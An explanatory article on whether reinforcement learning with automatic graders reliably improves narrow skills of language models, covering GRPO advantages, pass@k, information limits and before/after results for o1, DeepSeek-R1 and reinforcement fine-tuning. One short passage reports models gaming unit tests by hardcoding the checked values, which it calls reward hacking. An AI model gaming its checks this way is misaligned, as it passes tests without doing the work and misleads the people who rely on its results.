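# Whether reinforcement learning can automatically improve narrow capabilities of language models

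## The claim and how the training works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL's best-known successes in the 2010s were in games such as Go. Since 2024, AI developers have used it on a large scale to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mainly for mathematics, programming and other work whose results a computer can check.

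Many developers now believe that RL will reliably make a language model better at a task if a machine can score the results. This belief concerns narrow capabilities, meaning skill at one bounded kind of task with its own measure of success. Examples include competition mathematics and medical coding (translating patients' records into standard billing codes).

### What proponents claim

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the shortest version of the claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei argues that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". The prediction has five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes only seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check tracks the solution's real quality, and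 the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks (standard tests), and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because AI solved those benchmarks with many methods, of which RL was only one. The words "possible to solve" also leave room to excuse any task on which training fails.

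Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have argued for this claim from their own results. In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, who works on RL there, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, that the field finally had an algorithm capable of "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop". Douglas thought the evidence was conclusive only in competitive programming and mathematics. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, telling Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that scores on a wide variety of tasks rise log-linearly with training length, so each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same number of points.

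Patel objected that companies were building one custom training setup after another to teach models how to use Excel, Slack or a web browser, and that a system that learned the way people do would not need them. Amodei answered that developers gather many varied tasks so that the model generalizes beyond them, just as they gather varied text in the first stage of training, and that the aim was never to cover every skill. Douglas had earlier described the matter as a budget decision, in which a developer can spend money on computing or on people's time to build tasks and give feedback. So even the proponents expect to pay for some human work, but they and their critics disagree about how much each new skill requires.

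The claim combines three questions: whether scores on a task reliably rise when developers apply RL to it, whether the model becomes able to do something it could not do before, and whether the process can run without skilled human work. The answer can be yes to one and no to another. A score may rise because the model now gives on its first try an answer that it used to give on one try in ten. That helps users, but the model could already produce the answer. Or a model may gain a new ability after engineers have spent months writing tasks, repairing faulty scoring programs and restarting failed runs, in which case little besides the scoring is automatic.

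### From predicting text to scoring attempts

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "large language model" for any large model that is built on the transformer, a type of neural network, and processes language, computer code, images or commands to software tools. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training can make any response more or less likely by changing the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine the probabilities.

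Nathan Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) divides training into pretraining, then mid-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then RL. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of web text. Trenton Bricken, another Anthropic researcher, pointed out in the 2025 conversation with Patel that this signal is rich because the model gets some credit at every token, according to the probability it gave to the token that came next. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers. The signal is just as rich, but somebody has to supply the answers. The examples now often include long written reasoning before the final result, which researchers call a chain of thought.

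In RL, the model writes its own attempt, perhaps thousands of tokens long, and gets one score for all of it. This provides far less information per token than the earlier stages do, but the developer needs no example answer, only a way to recognise success, and the model may succeed by any method.

Researchers usually judge the effect of RL by comparing the trained model with a base model, meaning the model before that RL. The term can mislead because modern base models have already been trained on a good deal of reasoning. Lambert doubts that a "true base model" with minimal chain-of-thought ability still exists anywhere, because developers now mix reasoning examples into mid-training to prepare models for RL. Lambert also reports that RL now uses more computing than pretraining on balance, and that large runs train models on about a million environments. Each environment consists of a task,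 tools, a starting state and a scoring program.

### Human preferences and automatic checks

The first widely used form of RL for language models relied on human judgement, following the pattern set by OpenAI's InstructGPT in March 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on answers that people had written, asked people to compare pairs of the model's responses, and trained a second model (the reward model) to predict which response people would prefer. It then used RL to train the first model to produce responses with higher predicted preference. This method is better at making a model pleasant to use than at making it correct because, as Douglas told Patel, people are bad judges of which answer is better and tend to favour longer ones.

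Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer, a unit test (a small program that tests a piece of code) or a proof checker. Any program or model that scores attempts is a grader, and a grader that checks correctness by rule is a verifier. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which published its models with their data and code, introduced the name RLVR. It used about 30,000 training prompts. Roughly half were school and competition mathematics problems, for which the verifier extracted the final answer and compared it with the key. The rest were instructions with a constraint that a short program could test. Results on school mathematics got worse when a reward model's scores were added to the verifier's.

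A rule-based grader is harder to sway with flattery than a human one, but models can still cheat it. Douglas described models that worked out which values a unit test checked for and wrote them directly into the code. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well with the grader without doing the intended task.

Lambert and colleagues presented RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods, which had trained models on their own successful reasoning or on the results of running their code. OpenAI had already applied the idea to a large system, o1, which appeared in September 2024, two months before *Tülu 3*. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that mathematics scores rose steadily as the company used more computing for RL. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025)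 describes as the first model with downloadable weights to match or surpass o1. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a base model without SFT. It trained R1 with SFT on reasoning, then RL on reasoning, then SFT on the model's own selected outputs, and finally another round of RL. By December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

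### One step of training

The goal of RLVR fits on one line. As *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, writes it, training looks for the weights θ that maximise the expected reward:

E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x)

Here D is the collection of tasks, x is one task, π is the model with weights θ, y is the model's attempt at x, and r is the reward from the verifier. E means the average over tasks and attempts. If a correct attempt gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, this average is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The formula doesn't reward variety, so a model that can solve a problem in five ways scores no higher than a model that always uses the same correct method.

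Developers often limit how much training changes the model. Lambert and colleagues did this by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of a reference copy. With a weak penalty, the model drifted further and its average score across all their tests usually fell, even though training was still raising the reward on the target task.

Several algorithms can pursue this goal. *Tülu 3* used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains an additional network to estimate how well the model should expect to do, so that each attempt has something to beat. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative that many later projects adopted, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It drops the additional network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. With a verifier as the grader, one step goes like this:

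1. The training program draws a prompt from the task collection, for example a word problem whose answer is 18.
2. The model produces a group of rollouts, or complete attempts. Because the software picks tokens at random, the attempts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
3. The grader extracts the final answer from each attempt and gives 1 if it is 18 and 0 if it is anything else.
4. The program turns each reward into an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse the attempt did than its group.
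5. The program changes the weights, raising the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowering it in attempts with a negative one. A limit on the size of the change keeps one lucky group from moving the model too far.

The updated model then produces the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats. The training is automatic in the sense that no person has to intervene between steps.

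The formula for the advantage of attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, which is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two pushes up and six pushes down add up to zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, notes that implementations differ in how they compute the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation gives +1.62 and −0.54, but the same attempts gain.

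The same arithmetic for other results shows where the signal comes from:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

Training strongly raises the probability of a rare success and strongly lowers that of a rare failure. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about the task from that group, even though it took as much computing as any other. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

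How much the model can learn therefore depends on how often it already succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in four attempts, about 90 percent of groups of eight will contain both a success and a failure. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain any success. Increasing the group size to 64 raises that figure only to about 6 percent. If the model never succeeds, the process has nothing to start from, and Douglas conceded to Patel that the model has to succeed sometimes in order to learn. In Go, one of the two players always wins, so a program that plays against itself always gets a signal. Whether a language model gets one on a hard task depends on what it has learned in pretraining and SFT, and on a person or program choosing tasks of the right difficulty.

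The method also assigns credit crudely, because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a muddled argument that reaches a correct answer, and it makes every step of a careful solution less likely if a slip at the end makes the answer wrong. Much of this should average out over many attempts, since good steps should appear more often in successful ones. *DeepSeekMath* found that scoring individual steps worked better than this method. However, that requires a grader that can judge a step, which is much harder to build than one that checks a final number.

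### Measuring one attempt and many

The usual measure of success is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over a test set. A second measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves. At large *k* researchers also call it coverage. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, give the standard way to estimate it. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them succeed, then

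pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, chosen at random from the *n*, are all failures. For the eight attempts above, with two correct, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is 0.46 and pass@4 is 0.79.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that solves each of 100 test problems on one attempt in ten has a pass@1 of 10 percent and a pass@50 above 99 percent. If training makes it solve 50 of the problems every time and the other 50 never, pass@1 rises to 50 percent and pass@50 falls to 50 percent. The trained model is much better for someone who asks each question once, but the original is better for someone who can make fifty attempts and has a verifier to pick out a correct answer.

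Pass@k also has a weakness when the grader checks only a short final answer. With many attempts, some will be correct by luck, and Oh and colleagues warn that an attempt with faulty reasoning then counts as a success.

### Sharpening, discovery and two sources of confusion

These measures bear on whether RL creates new ability. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), a trained model may be only a "sharper" version of the base model, or it may give real probability to reasoning that the base model was unlikely to produce. Sharpening means that the trained model more often produces solutions the base model already produces, while discovery means that it produces solutions the base model would not produce in any feasible number of attempts.

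The word "feasible" is needed because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability. In principle, a base model could produce any proof by chance, so without that word discovery would be impossible by definition. The line between sharpening and discovery therefore has to be a practical one, and experiments can only approximate it. A solution that the base model finds once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1.3 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 128, so a researcher who stops there will probably record it as absent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* concludes that the gains so far are mostly sharpening, but Douglas objected that experiments of this kind used little RL computing compared with what went into the base models.

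Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another, can make it hard to tell whether RL improved a model's abilities. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used it to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. A small model can learn solutions from its teacher that it would never have found alone, and a test will then show new ability that did not come from the small model's own trial and error. The practice is common. According to Lambert, several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models with RL and then distil them into the single model they release.

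Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's earlier training data, can also inflate test scores. If a model saw the test during pretraining, a little more training may be enough for it to recall the answers, and the higher score looks like improved skill. To avoid being misled by their own tests, Lambert and colleagues removed overlapping questions from their training data and set aside a group of tests whose results they did not look at while developing the models. Few companies publish enough about their data for an outsider to check whether they did the same.

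### Which evidence answers which question

The most direct way to test whether RL reliably raises scores is to compare scores before and after training. The comparison needs a fair starting point and test questions that were not in the training data, and a list of published successes may leave out the runs that failed. Studies that vary the amount of compute show how long scores keep rising. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an S-shaped curve fits large runs, which means the gains eventually level off. Amodei's straight line could be the middle of such a curve.

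To test whether a reward caused a model's score to rise, researchers train a model on random or wrong rewards as a placebo. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes an experiment in which even random rewards improved mathematical reasoning considerably. When random rewards produce such a gain, the training has brought out something the model already had.

To test whether abilities are new, researchers give the base model many attempts and compare its coverage with that of the trained model. With a public model, they can rarely be sure what was in its earlier training data. Some therefore build artificial tasks, or train small models from scratch on known data, so that they know exactly which skills were present at the start. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a paper from 2025, used this approach and found real gains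 in coverage only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the RL tasks were at the edge of what the model could do. Such experiments give the clearest evidence on whether RL produces new abilities, but they use small models and artificial problems. Theory can also set limits on what the update rule could achieve in principle, if its assumptions hold for real systems.

Test scores contain almost no information about how much human labour the training required. Evidence about that comes from attempts to automate the whole process, audits of graders for errors, and developers' accounts of the work they did during a run. *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes RL methods as relatively fragile and in need of very careful tuning, which casts some doubt on the word "automatically". Deployed models show what the full industrial process can achieve on real work, but they are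 poor evidence about RL alone, since a released model also depends on pretraining, SFT, distillation and the people who ran each stage.

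## What theory predicts

### How often the model gets a signal

The rewards in a GRPO group teach the model something only if the group is mixed, meaning that it contains at least one success and one failure. Suppose the model makes *G* attempts at a task and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

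1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about an 81 percent chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. That chance falls to 1.6 percent if the model succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. *DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a way of sorting training tasks by difficulty, counts a task as medium if at least 80 percent of its groups are mixed. With groups of eight, that means a success rate between about 18 and 82 percent.

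Larger groups don't solve the problem. When *p* is small, the chance of a mixed group is close to *G* times *p*, so doubling the group size doubles both that chance and the number of attempts. The model still has to make about 1/*p* attempts for each mixed group, or a thousand attempts at a success rate of 0.1 percent. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the average learning signal also shrinks in proportion to *p*.

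An average success rate over many tasks can also mislead. If a model always solves half of its training tasks and never solves the other half, its average is 50 percent, but it never produces a mixed group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) therefore uses the formula only as a reference point for attempts of equal difficulty. The paper also notes that a group that isn't mixed can still change the weights if the developer penalises drift from a reference model, although that change carries no information about the task.

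*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the number of groups containing a success predicts the outcome of training. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a key usually opens a chest, but after a few failures the player does better to switch to another tool. They controlled how often these games showed the switch, then applied GRPO. Before each run, they used the base model to calculate the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch. Runs had a 10% chance of learning to switch when this number was about 10, a 50% chance at about 35, and a 90% chance at about 80. For the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs with groups of four learned to switch, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256 did, because a second win in the same group adds little.

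The threshold of 35 is specific to this toy world and training recipe. More generally, when successes are rare, a skill that looks impossible to learn may only need more training. At one level of rarity, no run learned the switch with the usual amount of training, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times as much.

### Where ideal training would end

The mixed-group formula concerns the speed of learning. Another result gives the end point that training would reach if it worked perfectly. If the developer penalises drift from the base model, training maximises

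E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model and π the trained one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

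If correct responses receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones receive 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). With β = 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148, so a success rate of 0.1 percent becomes 0.148 / (0.999 + 0.148), or about 13 percent.

| Success rate of the base model | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | Success rate at the optimum, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99% |
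| 10% | 81% | 94% |
| 1% | 15% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weaker penalty raises the final success rate. With β = 0.1, a starting rate of 0.1 percent would rise to about 96 percent. As β approaches zero, the final rate approaches 100 percent for any starting rate above zero, but a starting rate of zero stays at zero whatever the penalty.

The last row is the basis for the claim that RL cannot take a model beyond its base model's support, the set of responses to which the base model gives nonzero probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, show that the ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor and leaves the support unchanged. Removing the penalty does not lift this limit, because training cannot reward a response that the model never produces. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*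 (2026) still gives this as a limit on standard methods.

### Whether the base model is a hard limit

The argument is valid, but it rules out almost nothing, because a base model gives hardly any response a probability of exactly zero. Softmax, the function that turns the model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, uses exponentials, which are never zero. A response is out of reach only if the sampling software cuts off the least likely tokens. Under the theorem, training could still find a solution with a starting probability of one in a trillion, but the obstacle is the number of attempts it would take.

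An experiment also can't easily distinguish a tiny probability from zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, a researcher can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 0.037 percent. If the true rate were 0.037 percent, the formula with β = 0.2 would give the trained model a success rate of about 5 percent. This would look like a new ability, although training had only increased a probability that was already above zero.

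Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* that if the base model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of graded attempts needed for training grows roughly as 1/α. That number is manageable when α is one in a thousand. But if the model can only guess among *k* tokens at each of *N* positions, α is 1/k^N, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the response. A 20-token answer with ten options per token would take on the order of 10²⁰ attempts. In the worst case, no other way of learning from the same pass/fail scores does much better. A grader that checked the response after every token would reduce the requirement to something like *N* times *k* checks, or 200 in this example.

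These proofs assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response and that training changes only the last layer of the network. Most real problems have many acceptable solutions, so a model is more likely to succeed by chance. The result is still a better guide than the support argument because it gives a reason to expect trouble with long solutions that the base model is very unlikely to start correctly.

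Another weakness of the formula for the optimum is that it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so practice on one task changes its behavior on others. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from other obstacles to try something else after repeated failure.

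*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this could take a model from easy problems to hard ones. In its mathematical model, a small transformer already performs each single operation perfectly and has to learn to apply a sequence of them in order. If all the problems are long, the transformer almost never succeeds and barely learns. If some are short, it learns those first, and can then solve slightly longer ones often enough to keep learning from them. This works smoothly when the problems at each level of difficulty are only a few times longer than those at the level below. With larger jumps, scores stay flat for a long time before they suddenly rise. The researchers saw the same patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers with more and more digits.

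However, shared weights do not always help. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model also has them, yet in the worst case the amount of training needed still grows exponentially. Sharing helps in Huang and colleagues' setting because the hard problems use the same skills as the easy ones. Sharing can also do harm. The formula for a single prompt implies that ideal training never lowers pass@k, for any *k*. But *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to strategies that the model uses across many prompts. Training can then favour the strategy that works best on average, and the model can stop solving problems that only another strategy would solve.

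A success rate above zero does not guarantee that the model will learn the right method either. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives an example in which one choice always earns the reward and the opposite choice earns it half the time. A good enough base model learns the better choice, but a poor one can get stuck on the worse choice because each lucky success reinforces it. The poor model's score may improve during training, but it levels off well below the best possible score.

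### How much a pass or fail can teach

Several researchers have tried to measure RL's limits in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass/fail score can provide at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.47 bits at 10 percent and about 0.011 bits at 0.1 percent, because a failure that everyone expected is hardly news. Patel compared this with supervised learning in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample*. Showing the model a correct answer to which it gave a probability of 0.1 percent provides −log₂(0.001), or about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much.

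Patel added that a model spends most of its training at low success rates. Under the usual scaling laws, going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much computing as going from one in 100 to one in ten, so RL is informative only late in training. Before then, its updates are also erratic, because most batches contain no success and an occasional one produces a huge correction. Patel concluded that RL would inevitably seem only to draw out existing abilities, because it cannot learn much where the model lacks them. Unlike the support argument, this one concerns efficiency, so it leaves open what RL could do with a very large computing budget.

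The gap between pretraining and RL widens as attempts get longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the training run. At that rate, pretraining would get 30,000 bits from 10,000 tokens, while RL gets at most one bit from an attempt of that length.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, contains a short proof of the limit. The update after an attempt is the direction in weight space that would make the attempt more likely, multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on the model and the attempt, so all the information about what the grader rewards must come through the advantage, which is a single number. According to the article, the limit applies to this family of algorithms, and other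 kinds of RL could learn more from an attempt, for instance by training the model to predict what it will observe.

If RL provides so little information, a small number of weights should be able to store all of it. The company tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it. A run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, provides at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. The smallest possible LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has about 3 million weights, and training it worked as well as training the whole network. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits in its entire training.

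That experiment shows that RL's changes are compact, but compact changes can be important. For example, ten bits are enough to choose one of a thousand strategies that a model already has. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, argues that the small update is an advantage because every bit concerns success at the task. Most of the information from pretraining concerns the exact wording of web text, which has little to do with solving a problem. As evidence, the essay cites that RL can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, and that imitating the model's own successful attempts works less well than RL even though it gives a signal on every token. It also argues that such a focused change does little damage to other skills.

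The comparison with pretraining is not quite fair, as the essay acknowledges, because those ten steps build on trillions of tokens of earlier training. According to the essay, RL can only produce a model close to the base model and could not teach a model language from scratch, so developers first use mid-training to raise the success rate to a useful level. Patel agrees on that practical point.

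### When pass/fail rewards lead to discovery

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that whether RL sharpens or discovers depends on how developers set it up. In their account, pass/fail rewards mostly sharpen when attempts are short (under about 8,000 tokens) and the training problems are narrow, such as a set of competition questions. The easiest way to earn more reward is then to repeat whatever has already worked. Each success makes the same solution more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives. In their own earlier work, models trained with pass/fail rewards on 12,000 mathematics problems rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed in all of many attempts. Models rewarded for progress within an attempt solved many such problems.

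In theory, reinforcement learning should lead a model to discover new solutions when it learns to chain skills it already has. The important condition is that the model is better at checking an answer than at producing one. Attempts in which the model checks and revises its answer are then more likely to end correctly than those in which it stops at its first answer, so training reinforces checking. Attempts grow longer, with more rounds of revision, until the model writes solutions that the base model would almost never have produced. The model may improve further when it is allowed longer attempts than it was in training.

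A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a problem has ten steps, the model gets each step right one time in five, and it can always recognise a wrong step. If it tries each step once, it solves the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. If it checks its work and tries each step up to ten times, it gets each step right 89 percent of the time and solves the whole problem 32 percent of the time. The model can learn to check its steps by practising on problems with only one or two steps, so training does not depend on the one-in-ten-million success.

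Real models check their work less reliably, and the benefit shrinks quickly if they accept wrong steps or reject right ones. One long attempt may also contain dozens of tries, so comparing it with one short attempt by the base model exaggerates the gain. Still, this mechanism explains how a method that can only reinforce what the model does could lead to solutions the model did not previously reach.

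### What experiments have to settle

A model can have every component skill a task requires and still not improve with RL. In the artificial tasks of *Primitives and Paths* (2026), RL improved only models that already produced some complete solutions. It did not help models that had mastered every component but never combined them. After supervised training showed these models how to combine the components, RL produced large gains. The paper proposes measuring, before training, how often a model reaches a full solution and which component skills it has.

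Theory therefore predicts fairly firmly that RL should raise a model's score on tasks it already solves a few percent of the time, if the grader is accurate and the model does not settle on a second-best method. For tasks the model almost never solves, the result depends on how small the starting success rate is, whether easier tasks exercise the same skills, and whether their difficulty rises gradually enough for progress on one level to help with the next. These facts have to be established by experiments on real models and real collections of tasks, because no proof can supply them.

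## Scores before and after training

The simplest test of these predictions is to score a model before and after RL on one kind of task. Developers have done this in fields as different as competition mathematics, genetics, tax and physics. Most of their published results are gains, and some are very large.

A higher score after training shows that the combination of starting model, training tasks, grader, settings and RL worked. To find out which part was responsible, researchers need a further comparison, such as the starting model with a better prompt, or the same model after SFT on the same data. Few studies include one, and those that do sometimes attribute much less of the gain to RL.

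### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students, to measure o1's steady improvement during RL. The finished model solved 74 percent of the 2024 questions with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, solved 12 percent. This is not a true before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI did not name the model it trained o1 from.

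A cleaner comparison shows a much smaller gain. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming, and its rating in simulated Codeforces programming contests rose from 1,673 to 1,807, or from the 89th percentile of human competitors to the 93rd.

The same programming model's score also depended on the rules of the test. OpenAI entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote many programs for each problem, and a separate procedure chose which ones to submit. It scored 213 points this way, and would have averaged 156 if the submissions had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. A before-and-after comparison therefore means little unless both tests allow the same number of attempts and the same help in choosing among them.

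DeepSeek disclosed far more about its own training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the run that turned DeepSeek-V3 Base into R1-Zero by RL alone. The grader compared final answers in mathematics with a key and ran programs against test cases. It also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the required markers. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over the run. The run went through its question set 1.6 times, which implies a set of roughly 208,000 questions.

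During this run, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised the final score to 86.7 percent. The 2024 questions had been public for months, so contamination may explain part of the rise. Another part came from a human decision to double the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, after which both the accuracy and the length of the responses jumped.

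Guo and colleagues also published R1's scores before and after each of its two rounds of RL:

| Test | Before first RL round | After | Before second RL round | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad, %) | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, %) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair, %) | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
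| Arena-Hard (quality of general answers, %) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first round of training focused on reasoning, and mathematics scores rose by about 15 points while the score for general answers fell. The second round added rewards for answers that people would prefer. The score for general answers then rose by almost 17 points, and mathematics scores barely changed. In each round, scores rose most on the tasks that the new rewards targeted, which is good evidence that the rewards caused the gains.

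Software engineering is a rough control. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering tasks because checking each attempt takes a long time, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general model.

Later models score close to the maximum on some of the tests that o1 became known for. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 50.6 percent and o1 scored 77.3 percent. A chart in BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) gives 96.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 89.5 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open model. These models differ from o1 in size, data and every stage of training, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of RL. Training runs on a single domain are more useful for measuring that effect.

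### OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning

In December 2024 OpenAI began offering RL as a service, called reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). It is the closest any product has come to RL that needs only a score. Customers supplied example tasks and chose a grader, and OpenAI ran the training, using default settings unless the customer changed them.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* demonstrated the technique by training o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o1, to identify the genes that cause rare diseases. A biologist from Berkeley Lab and several partner institutions had extracted patients' symptoms, and the gene responsible for each disease, from hundreds of published case reports. The model read which symptoms a patient did and did not have, then ranked the genes most likely to be responsible. The grader gave 1 if the correct gene came first, about 0.7 if it came second, and less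 for lower places. OpenAI trained the model on about 1,100 cases and tested it on about 200 others. No gene was the correct answer in both sets, so the model could not succeed by memorising which symptoms went with which gene.

Training raised the share of cases in which o1-mini put the correct gene first from 17 to 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for the full o1. With 200 cases, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 17 and 31 percent only about one time in a thousand, but a gap as large as the one between 25 and 31 percent nearly one time in five. The improvement is therefore solid, but the lead over o1, which the presenters emphasised, could be luck. The presenters also said that models would learn "to reason in entirely new ways" from a few dozen examples. The scores can't establish that, because a model that had only become better at ordering its guesses would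 get the same result.

*Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025) describes an outside attempt at a similar task. The model received the name of a disease or trait and a list of genes from one region of the genome, and had to rank the genes by relevance. Llama 3.1-8B was trained on about 600 examples, and each answer's score was 1 divided by the correct gene's place in the ranking. The test set had about 270 questions and again shared no correct genes with the training set. The model ranked the correct gene first on 24 percent of these questions before training and 50 percent after, which matched a Llama model nine times as large without this training. The training took about 12 hours and cost $50.

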